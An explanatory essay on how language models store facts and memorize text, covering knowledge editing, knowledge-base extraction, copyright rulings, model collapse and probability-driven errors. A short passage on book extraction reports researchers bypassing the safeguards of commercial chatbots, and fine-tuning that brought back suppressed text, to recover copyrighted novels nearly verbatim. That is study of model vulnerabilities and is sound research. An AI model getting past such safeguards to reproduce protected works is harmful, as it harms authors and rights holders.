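Li's results suggest that models of a given size lack many obscure facts, while Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had encoded nearly everything they were asked. The two tests differ in how obscure their facts are. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models had probably seen, and even the least-viewed articles they used come from Wikipedia, which developers rarely leave out of training data. Li's hardest questions include some about computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, and even the best models answered no more than about 28% of tier 7.

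The effect of thinking supports this reading, because thinking can help a model find a stored fact but can't restore one that the weights don't contain. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, Li found an average gain of 2.3 percentage points from thinking. The gain was largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7.

Strictly, compression has lost a fact only if the training text contained it and the weights no longer hold enough information to identify it. By Calderon and colleagues' test, GPT-5 could have lost about 5% of the Wikipedia facts in this sense, and Gemma 3 1B about 86%. The 21.5% that GPT-5 recalled only with thinking were not lost, because thinking does not change the weights. A refusal does not show a loss either, since the weights may still hold the answer.

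The 12% of facts that GPT-5 encoded but never recalled are harder to classify, because some may be only partly stored. Suppose the weights narrow a bassist's name down to eight equally likely candidates, and clues in the prompt's paragraph rule out seven of them. The model completes the sentence correctly, but 3 bits of the answer came from the prompt. Wang, Xu and Guo's theorem predicts this kind of partial storage. Calderon and colleagues' test would count such a fact as encoded but not recalled, even though compression had discarded part of it. With open models, researchers could look for partial storage by measuring the probability of the right answer with and without the paragraph, instead of only marking answers right or wrong.

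## Whether a language model works like a database

If a database holds a bassist's name, any valid query for it returns the name. GPT-5 sometimes needs the surrounding paragraph as a prompt, yet people have long described language models as databases of facts. We can test the comparison, because a well-designed database offers four guarantees:

- It keeps one record for each fact.
- It gives the same answer however someone puts the question.
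- Changing a record updates every answer that depends on it and leaves the rest alone.
- Its owner can list the contents, so a missing record means that the database does not hold the fact.

Databases of general facts, called knowledge bases, usually store triples such as (France, capital, Paris). Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, has 1.6 billion of them. It gives every entity its own identifier, which distinguishes the city of Paris from the Trojan prince.

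### Filling in blanks

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues suggested in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) that a language model might replace a database of facts. They turned the facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and credited a model with a fact if its first choice for the gap was right. The best model was the larger version of BERT, a 340-million-parameter Google model trained to restore hidden words. It got 32.3% of about 34,000 Wikidata facts right. A conventional program got 33.8% by extracting facts from sentences known to state them, with generous help in matching names.

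BERT got some answers right by guessing common ones. Always giving the most common answer for each type of fact would have scored 22.0%, and BERT did better when the answer appeared often in its training text, but not when the subject did. But on facts such as capitals, where nearly every subject has a different answer, BERT scored 74.5% and always giving the most common answer scored 1.8%, so BERT had clearly stored some facts.

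Petroni and colleagues used one wording per type of fact, and found that other wordings could give better or worse results. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that other researchers then raised BERT's scores significantly by asking for the same fact in several ways, which would make no difference with a database. In 2020 Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found that BERT often filled the blank with the same word in "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___".

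Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, trained models with up to 11 billion parameters to answer ordinary questions without consulting any documents, a task they called closed-book question answering. Larger models did better. But *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) reports that the model BART had trouble both remembering the details of passages and answering questions about what it had remembered.

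### Changing a single fact

Work on the inside of transformers gave the database comparison some support. Every transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, and in 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues described this network as a memory of keys and values:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the internal state at a token. The more closely it matches a key $k_i$, the more of the value $v_i$ the layer adds to its output. Many keys responded to recognizable patterns in text, and in the upper layers the values often favoured tokens that tend to follow those patterns. But this sum usually combines hundreds of entries, whereas a database looks up one row.

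In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used this idea to edit single facts. They first scrambled the subject's name in a prompt, then restored internal states one at a time to see which of them brought back the right answer. The feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the name, mattered most. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they changed one matrix $W$ in such a layer, whose columns are the values $v_i$:

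$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wa)\,(C^{-1}a)^\top}{a^\top C^{-1} a}$$

The vector $a$ lists how strongly the tower's name matches each key, so $Wa$ is the layer's old output. The new output $v$ leads the model to answer "Rome", and $C$ summarizes the matches that occur in ordinary text. After the edit, the model also placed the tower in Rome when the prompt was worded differently.

The formula also implies that such an edit can change the outputs for other names. If another name has match strengths $b$, its output moves in the same direction by a fraction $b^\top C^{-1}a \,/\, a^\top C^{-1}a$ of the full change. The fraction is zero only if the two patterns have no overlap, as measured by $b^\top C^{-1}a$. Akshat Gupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that when they made many edits in sequence, the model first forgot other facts gradually and then broke down abruptly.

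Edits can also spread too little. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy, but Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2024 that edits often failed to carry over to related facts. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers where tracing located a fact were often not the best layers to edit. A successful edit therefore shows that changing weights can override an answer, but not that the researchers found a record of the fact.

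### Writing out the contents

A program can collect a language model's facts by querying it repeatedly, though nobody can list them by reading its weights. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) first asked GPT-4.1 for subject-predicate-object triples about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer. The model then picked out the named entities in its own answers, and each new one became the subject of another request. The process took ten rounds, 18 days and $14,136, and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities.

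Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, applied the method to prose. GPT-5-mini wrote roughly a million encyclopedia articles without a search tool, and the links in each article supplied subjects for new ones. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, built GPTKB 2.0, a newer knowledge base, from GPT-5.1. For the results in the table, an AI judge compared a sample of statements with web pages or, for LLMpedia, with Wikipedia.

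| | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 | LLMpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5-mini |
| Size | 100 million triples | 38.4 million triples | about 1 million articles |
| True | 75.5% | 92.8% | 68.4% |
| False | 19.5% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Undecided | 5.0% | 6.7% | 30.5% |

The rows are not directly comparable. GPTKB v1.5 identified entities only by name, so it merged the city of Munich with the film *Munich*. GPTKB 2.0 gives each entity an identifier and a short description, and the judge saw the descriptions too. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), a companion paper, reports that the share of true triples fell to 80.0% when the judge did not see them. Much of the apparent improvement from 75.5% may therefore come from making clear what each triple is about.

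The model learns from names in text, so the identifiers had to come from outside it. Hu and colleagues would have counted 365 members of the Eurozone using names alone. Identifiers reduced the count to 30, still more than the actual 21.

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, examined GPTKB v1.5, a knowledge base drawn from GPT-4.1. Of the nationalities it lists, 31.5% are American and only about 1% are Chinese, though the United States has 4.3% of the world's people. Among the people whose gender it gives, women outnumber men by 1.16 to 1, whereas Wikidata has about five men for every woman. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the developer deliberately corrected the gender imbalance. But GPT-4.1 gave a gender for only about 22% of people, and it may have done so more often for women. GPTKB 2.0 also lists twice as many men as women.

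Accuracy did not fall from round to round, although later rounds had more entities that are missing from Wikidata. This seems to conflict with the evidence that models answer questions about rare facts poorly, but here the model's output was not limited to particular facts. It could list an obscure village's country and language and omit its founding year, whereas a test question about the year can't be answered without it.

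In LLMpedia, by contrast, the share of supported claims fell from 94.0% in articles one link away from Bush to 56.0% six links away, while the undecided share rose from 4% to 43%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that models know much that Wikipedia cannot confirm. But there may also be no page to contradict a birthplace that a model invents for an obscure engineer. In a companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), they accept that the evidence cannot distinguish rare knowledge from plausible invention.

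It is also unclear when such a list is complete. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, limited the process to narrow topics. On ancient Babylon, GPT-4.1-mini stopped producing new entities after about three hours, at roughly 1,700. Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 after four days, including many invented names, and was still adding more.

Even the runs that ended did not produce a stable list. Giordano and Razniewski repeated the Babylon run with identical settings and random sampling turned off. Of all the entity names in any two runs, only about a third appeared in both, though more matched when the comparison allowed for different wordings. An entity missing from one run may still appear in the next.

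### One fact in several formats

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether different kinds of question draw on the same record of a fact. They put 230 simple facts, such as capitals and company headquarters, into six formats. In three, the model had to produce the answer by continuing a sentence, filling a gap or answering a question. In the other three, it had to pick the right option, pick the wrong option, or judge whether a statement was true. They tested copies of Olmo 3 7B saved at 105 points in its training.

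If one record served every format, a fact that the model could retrieve in one format should be available in another as soon as the model could handle that other format:

$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\; E(t)\big)$$

$E(f,t)$ is the point in training when the model first reliably retrieves fact $f$ in format $t$, and $E(f,\bar t)$ is the earliest point when it does so in any other format. $E(t)$ is the point when it can handle format $t$ at all, which Elhelo and colleagues define as succeeding on a quarter of the facts. The prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases, and in 50.3% of cases with a 32-billion-parameter model. Under a stricter standard for reliable retrieval, with fewer cases, the larger model's failure rate fell to 33.5%.

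A single incomplete record could explain some of these failures. If the weights narrow a company's headquarters down to three cities, the model can often pick the right one from four options but cannot reliably name it without them. Consistent with this, facts the model could only recognize carried over to formats other than true-or-false 3–42% of the time, compared with 40–90% for facts it could produce. An incomplete record does not explain why many facts the model could already produce failed to carry over, but a model that succeeds on only a quarter of the facts may still be learning the format.

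The evidence from inside models is stronger. Elhelo and colleagues searched OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models for small sets of components that a model needed for one fact in one format. The components were neurons in the feed-forward layers and attention heads, which move information between tokens. Switching off a set had to damage that fact in that format while sparing the same fact in other formats and other facts in the same format. Copying the set's activity into a prompt with the subject's name blanked out also had to restore the answer. For countries' official languages in OLMo 2 7B, switching off these sets reduced accuracy by 29–89% in the target format and by at most 8% elsewhere.

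This shows that some components matter for a fact in only one format, but it doesn't rule out that the formats also share a record of it. The search penalized any set that affected several formats, so it would have missed components used in every format. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that components outside the sets they found may contribute to the answer.

They found another reason why thinking helps recall. The next table shows how much accuracy dropped when Gemma 2 9B had to name a landmark's country.

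| Components switched off | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Those for the format being tested | 20–72% | 12–30% |
| Those for the most damaging other format | up to 8% | 11–31% |

When the model reasoned step by step, it relied less on the components for the question's format and more on those for other formats. So if developers try to remove a fact, such as private information about someone, and test only direct questions, the model might still reveal the fact when it judges a statement or reasons step by step.

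### The same question in another language

A database can attach labels in many languages to a single record. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, asked models for facts from Wikidata in 13 languages. They also had the models reason before answering, either in the question's language or in one the model chose after considering where the fact came from.

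| Language of the question | Direct answer | Reasoning in that language | Reasoning in a chosen language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.5% | 72.6% | 75.5% |
| Arabic | 43.3% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Japanese | 39.3% | 52.6% | 66.8% |

The set of facts varied somewhat between languages, so comparisons between rows are approximate, but within a row the model and the questions are the same. The model can fail a question asked in Japanese yet answer it correctly by way of another language, so its weights must hold information that the Japanese question alone does not bring out. Answers in different languages also agreed more often than the gain in accuracy alone would predict.

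A language model may store a separate record of a fact for each language, or a single record that is easier to retrieve in some languages than in others. Elhelo and colleagues describe the question as largely unanswered. Ghosh and colleagues found weak evidence of separate records in GPTKB v1.5, where only 22.6% of the chains of facts that led from English into another language returned to English.

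### Storage that depends on the question

Like a database, a language model holds a vast number of specific facts and can produce them without consulting documents. We can also reasonably measure how many facts fit in its weights and ask which are missing. But none of the four guarantees holds. A model is better described as storing many overlapping associations between cues and continuations, so a fact is available only to the extent that the question activates the right ones. This also accounts for the failure to reverse facts.

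Database designers store each fact once to avoid contradictions and save space. Picking one capital out of 200 cities takes 7.6 bits, so six fully separate copies, one for each of six formats, would take about 46 bits. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that separate storage may use up model capacity in this way, though nobody has measured how much the copies share. A model that stores such copies compresses facts inefficiently, even if it predicts text very well.

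Psychologists found in the 1970s that people, similarly, remember material best when the test resembles the way they learned it. Elhelo and colleagues point out the parallel but leave open whether models separate formats because the training text presents facts in different forms. Training a model on invented facts, each in a single format, would test this directly.

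## Verbatim recall and the "blurry JPEG" comparison

The best-known comparison for language models assumes that they can return only approximations of their training data, unlike a database, which returns its records exactly. It comes from *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023), a New Yorker essay published ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### A copier that changed the numbers

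The essay opens with a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company in 2013. A floor plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but on the copy all three were 14.13. To save space, the copier stored a single patch for areas of a scan that looked similar, and it had treated the three labels as similar enough. The wrong labels were sharp, so the reader had no warning of the error, as there would have been if they were blurry.

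Chiang then imagines someone who is about to lose the internet permanently and whose server can hold only 1% of the web's text. The person writes a program that stores statistical regularities instead of the words and answers questions with the gist. Chiang argues that ChatGPT is much the same, and that its false answers are compression artefacts like the copier's room sizes, plausible enough that we can detect them only by checking the original. ChatGPT also interpolates, much as an image program estimates a missing pixel from its neighbours. When a user asks it to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, it produces text somewhere between the two. Because ChatGPT paraphrases instead of quoting, it resembles a student who has understood the material. If it gave exact quotations from web pages, we would think of it as a slightly better search engine.

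Chiang offers two ways to check the comparison. The first is whether a model has learned the rules behind its training text. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator, but GPT-3 got only about 10% of five-digit sums right, so it had evidently not learned those rules. The second is whether companies would train new models on the output of old ones. A JPEG loses more detail every time someone re-saves it, so if a model's output is a degraded copy, companies should avoid training on it. Chiang accepts that the comparison would stop applying once models wrote text as good as the text they had learned from.

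Newer models have passed the arithmetic test, and the proofs of 2026 are far harder. The claim about false answers is partly right, because models do lose rare facts. But thinking lets a model recover many facts that it fails to give directly, while looking longer at a JPEG doesn't restore missing detail. GPT-5 also gave far fewer false answers when it could decline to answer, with no change to its weights.

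### Frozen orange juice and simulators

A week after the essay, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. JPEG tries to restore one particular picture, but ChatGPT only has to produce one of the many possible Wikipedia articles on a topic that would be as good as the existing one. Fortnow compares training to making orange juice concentrate. Training removes the randomness from human writing, as a factory removes water from juice, and generation adds fresh randomness to get something like the original.

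Fortnow connects this to the Kolmogorov structure function. Picking out the real article from a million suitable ones takes about 20 bits, and a model can drop those bits and still write an equally good article.

A reader of Fortnow's blog defended Chiang, pointing out that the "original picture" in the comparison is the knowledge in the text, not its exact wording. Most articles contain both facts and wording that could vary. There are thousands of good ways to describe a museum but only one correct founding year, so a model that rewords the description produces a paraphrase, while one that generates a different year gives a false answer. Fortnow describes an ideal model, which would leave out only the exact wording, but real models also leave out some of the years.

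The blogger Domenic would replace the JPEG comparison with the idea that language models are simulators, which comes from an essay by a writer known as Janus. The prompt sets the initial conditions, and the model runs the simulation forward one token at a time. ChatGPT's assistant is one character that the model can simulate. Domenic says this explains why the assistant may fail a word problem that the same model solves when asked to play an algebra teacher.

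A JPEG decodes to the same picture every time, so the simulator comparison better explains how a model's answer depends on the prompt. But it doesn't explain why a model can correctly give one museum's founding year and not another's, since a simulated historian can use only what the weights contain. The JPEG comparison is mostly about what a model retains, while the simulator comparison is mostly about how the model uses it.

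### Books that come back word for word

Chiang wrote that someone looking for an exact sequence in ChatGPT would never find it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), using 14 open models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50, about 37 words. They repeated this every ten characters throughout the book and counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding because even a model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would have only a 0.5% chance of producing all 50.

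We can convert these probabilities into code lengths. A passage that just meets the standard takes 10 bits, whereas 50 tokens of Wikipedia take about 145 bits at Chinchilla's rate. To check for false positives, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on a novel published after the models were trained. Every passage took at least 50 bits, except for the copyright notice and popular quotations.

The next table shows how much of a book lies in passages a model would reproduce with at least the given probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

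| Model | Book | At least 1% (under 7 bits) | At least 50% (1 bit or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% |

All three models had trained on both books. Llama 3.1 70B generated the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its first few words, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting and spelling. But the model had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, and most models memorized almost nothing of most books.

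Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this kind of output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from four chatbots in August and September 2025. They gave each model a book's opening words, asked it to continue, and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when simply asked, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the team bypassed their safeguards. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

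| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. They also come from a book on which the team expected extraction to work. Most other attempts recovered at most 10% of the book, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

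A model that refuses to reproduce a text may still have it stored in its weights. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned three leading models to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Some of the outputs matched a book for more than 460 words in a row. The paper's headline figure, that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much less reliable because it pools every match of five or more words across 100 attempts per excerpt. In the tests on new authors, matches of five to nine words made up 77% of the total.

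Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that such short matches can be coincidences or can come from words in the summary. The usual minimum length for a match is 50 tokens. A capable model can also copy text from its prompt, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that models do this about equally well with text that wasn't in their training data. But Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine and agrees that fine-tuning can bring out text that post-training had hidden.

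### How uneven the blur is

Repetition explains much of the difference between books. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) counted how often passages appeared in the training data of Comma, an open model. Given the start of a passage that appeared once, the model reproduced the next 50 tokens 0.9% of the time. For passages that appeared ten or more times, it did so 48.5% of the time, though the test included only 26 such passages.

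A good compressor should behave this way, for the same reason that it stores common facts before rare ones. Famous quotations fit this pattern too. As a further check, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. It could recite only widely copied passages, such as verses from the King James Bible. But developers' choices also matter. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4–6% for DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size.

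A model's output can fall between an exact copy of a passage and a paraphrase. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a model that had no chance of producing one passage exactly but an 86% chance of producing it with at most five small edits.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, therefore revise Chiang's comparison to say that some parts of the JPEG are much blurrier than others, and that the parts a model has memorized are lossless or nearly so. This fits the evidence better than an even blur. They also point out that nobody can pick out the weights that hold *Harry Potter*, whereas each picture in a folder of JPEGs has its own bits, so we can open or delete one without touching the rest.

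### Are the weights a copy?

If a model's weights contain a copy of a book, making the model and downloading it may each infringe copyright, even if nobody prompts it for the book. Authors who sue AI companies tend to describe models as giant copying machines, while the companies describe them as collections of statistical correlations. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from".

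On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts. In the judgment, quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court described the lyrics as "reproducibly fixed in the models" but did not decide how memorization works in detail. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court considered it irrelevant that the model stores the lyrics as probability values.

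OpenAI also relied on an exception in German law for text and data mining. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025) reports that the court applied this exception to the preparation of training data but not to training itself. The court reasoned that memorized lyrics serve no further purpose in data mining, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

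Days before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty Images argued that the model was itself an infringing copy. The court rejected this because the weights do not store the pictures, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*. The facts of the two cases also differed, although The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the rulings as a direct contradiction. The Munich court had lyrics that the model had reproduced almost word for word. Liu and colleagues suggest that similar evidence might have changed the result in London.

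According to Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026), no American court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of its training text. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge considered memorization only as a possible harm to book sales and found little evidence of it. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that a later appeals ruling about the legal database Westlaw went against an AI startup, but that the court stressed the case was not about generative AI.

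Cooper and Lemley, who has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits, expect American courts to treat a model as a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract from it. Under that rule, Llama 3.1 70B could be a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. The rule seems workable, though what the weights are deemed to contain would depend on how hard someone has tried to extract it. The rule would also make class actions difficult, because each author would need separate evidence about each book and model.

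### Training on generated text

Chiang predicted that OpenAI would make every effort to keep the output of language models out of GPT-4's training data. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI did not disclose how it built the dataset. Experiments have since tested the reasoning behind the prediction.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. This effect, which they called model collapse, is very similar to re-saving a JPEG repeatedly. Rare material disappears first. If one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain village, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and a later model trained only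 on that sample cannot restore it.

However, those models trained almost entirely on the output of the one before. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they compared the error $E_n$ after $n$ generations with the error $E_1$ after the first:

$$\text{replacing the data: } E_n = n\,E_1 \qquad \text{adding to the data: } E_n \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1$$

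Replacing the data makes the error ten times larger after ten generations, while adding to the data never makes it more than 1.64 times larger. Small language models followed a similar pattern. In Chiang's comparison, this means that re-saving a picture does little harm if we keep the original.

Developers now deliberately train models on generated text. It made up about 40% of the training mix for Phi 4, according to Microsoft's technical report (2024). Phi 4 still outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, on the MATH test (80.4% to 74.6%) and on difficult science questions (56.1% to 50.6%). By Chiang's criterion, lossy compression is no longer a good comparison for this kind of text.

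One reason is that developers can choose which outputs to train on. If an old model solves a problem in one of four attempts and a program can check the answers, the developer can train a new model only on the success. This check, which has no equivalent in re-saving a JPEG, adds information that the old model's output did not contain.

However, a teacher model can't supply an obscure fact it has lost, such as a museum's founding year. On SimpleQA, Phi 4 answered 3.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 39.4%. Training on generated text is probably not the main cause of that gap, since Phi 4 has only 14 billion parameters and Microsoft trained it to decline questions it was likely to get wrong. But developers still need documents that state such facts.

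## Whether "compressor" explains behaviour or restates the training objective

Chiang's JPEG comparison led to testable predictions about arithmetic and about training on generated text. The more general claim that a language model is a compressor is much harder to test, because it is true of every program that assigns probabilities to text. Critics therefore call it trivial, arguing that it restates what developers train a model to do and explains nothing about how the model behaves.

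### A label that fits everything

The legal scholar Matthew Sag makes this charge in *The Fallacy of Compression*. In the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors' lawyers cited an expert who likened training to lossy compression, and the lawyers argued that a model therefore only repeats its training text. Sag accepts the label in the computer scientist's sense but replies that it leaves open how much detail a model keeps and how much the lost detail matters. An MP3 encoder follows fixed rules to drop the same kinds of sound from every recording, whereas nobody can predict exactly which books a language model will keep word for word.

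The mathematics strengthens the charge, because any set of probabilities gives a code. By Shannon's estimates, a program that uses only the frequencies of the letters and the space needs about 4 bits per character of English, compared with 4.8 for a program that treats them all as equally likely. The letter-frequency program, gzip and Chinchilla are all compressors, so being a compressor can't explain why only Chinchilla can write fluent sentences.

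Calling a model a "lossy" compressor doesn't narrow the description much. In *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, the computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho counts any mismatch between a model's probabilities for text and the true ones as loss. A model may give too little probability to things people do write, or too much to things they don't, which can show up as hallucination. By this definition, every imperfect model is a lossy compressor. *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, a Princeton University post about work by Conklin and colleagues, grants that compression is "implicit in the very idea of a 'model'", though it argues that measuring the compression is new.

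Code length is the total loss in other units, so saying that language models stand out by compressing text well means that they stand out by having low loss. Explaining a model's good answers by its good compression is therefore explaining them by its low loss. That loss already covers text in which people ask and answer questions, and two models with the same loss can still get different facts right.

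The label "compressor" also seems to fit opposite outcomes without predicting which will occur. We can say that the compressor kept the book if a model recites *Harry Potter*, or that it lost the date if the model invents a museum's founding year.

On its own, the label "compressor" only restates the training objective. To explain a model's behaviour, defenders of the label have to add a claim about what the objective rewards, how much memory the model has, or what kind of structure it has found.

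### Errors that follow from the objective

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started from the training task and worked out which errors it should cause. A model that predicts text should favour probable text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. One of their tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. By Bayes' rule,

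$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

Here the input is the coded message and the output is the decoded sentence. Only one sentence fits a given message, so a model that had learned the cipher perfectly would give every other sentence a probability of zero, and $P(\text{output})$ would make no difference. But suppose the model has learned the cipher imperfectly and, from the letters alone, rates the right sentence 100 times more likely than a rival. If the rival is 10,000 times more common in English, the model will give the rival a higher probability.

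Taking logarithms turns the formula into a two-part code, in which the model picks the sentence that gives the shortest total description of the sentence and of the message given the sentence. Being more common shortens the rival's description by 13.3 bits, while its poor fit to the letters adds only 6.6. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they do it.

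"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks. The researchers took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, then swapped some words for unlikely ones of the same length and shuffled the result to get highly improbable sentences. They also compared common tasks with rare ones of equal difficulty. For example, the cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, which people use to hide spoilers, appears in internet text about 60 times as often as the cipher that shifts each letter 2 places.

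| Task | Comparison | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Probable or improbable answer | 51% or 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probable or improbable answer | 97% or 53% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | Probable or improbable input | 21% or 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common or rare version of the rules | 42% or 23% |

The errors often looked like fluent English. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." An inability to identify individual letters is unlikely to be the cause, since both models could spell at least 99.8% of 1,000 single-token words. A journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and again found effects of probability.

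These predictions could easily have failed. A program that shifts letters back by a fixed rule is equally accurate on ordinary and shuffled sentences, and a model that had fully learned the rule would have been too. But the objective explains only the direction of the errors, not why the model had learned the cipher imperfectly.

Reasoning models provide a further test, because their developers also train them with rewards for correct answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tasks with an early version of OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but it returned when the team made the tasks harder, for instance by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i". On acronyms, o1 scored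 100% using first letters and 99.9% using second letters, but it wrote far more reasoning when using second letters. So training on rewards weakened the effect of probability but did not remove it.

Later work suggests that "probable" can't simply mean "often mentioned". *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asked models about the results of policy studies. Step-by-step reasoning multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 17 in general but by only about 5 when the result was counter-intuitive. A study's citation count made no significant difference. Models were right only 39% of the time about one of the best-known experiments, in which more parents came late to day-care centres after the centres introduced fines for lateness. A general expectation that fines deter people may have outweighed the specific finding, as the rival sentence does in the cipher. That explanation would be more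 convincing if researchers had measured the expectation separately.

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to make such measurements. The method gives a model random letters and asks which of the 26 possible alphabet shifts produced them. The letters contain no evidence for any shift, so a consistent preference must come from the model.

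The training objective therefore explains a model's behaviour, at least in part. But McCoy and colleagues' argument would work equally well if the model were called a "predictor" instead of a "compressor".

### What a memory limit adds

Compression explains something that the training objective alone doesn't when we specify how many bits a model can store. With 1 bit of memory per random digit, no model can get its error rate below about 42%. Because this limit holds for every compressor, including gzip, we can apply it without knowing how the model works.

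A limit can also imply which things a model will drop. Huang and colleagues proved a simple ranking for networks that learn a mixture of linear tasks with no features in common. The value of keeping feature $j$ of task $k$ is

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

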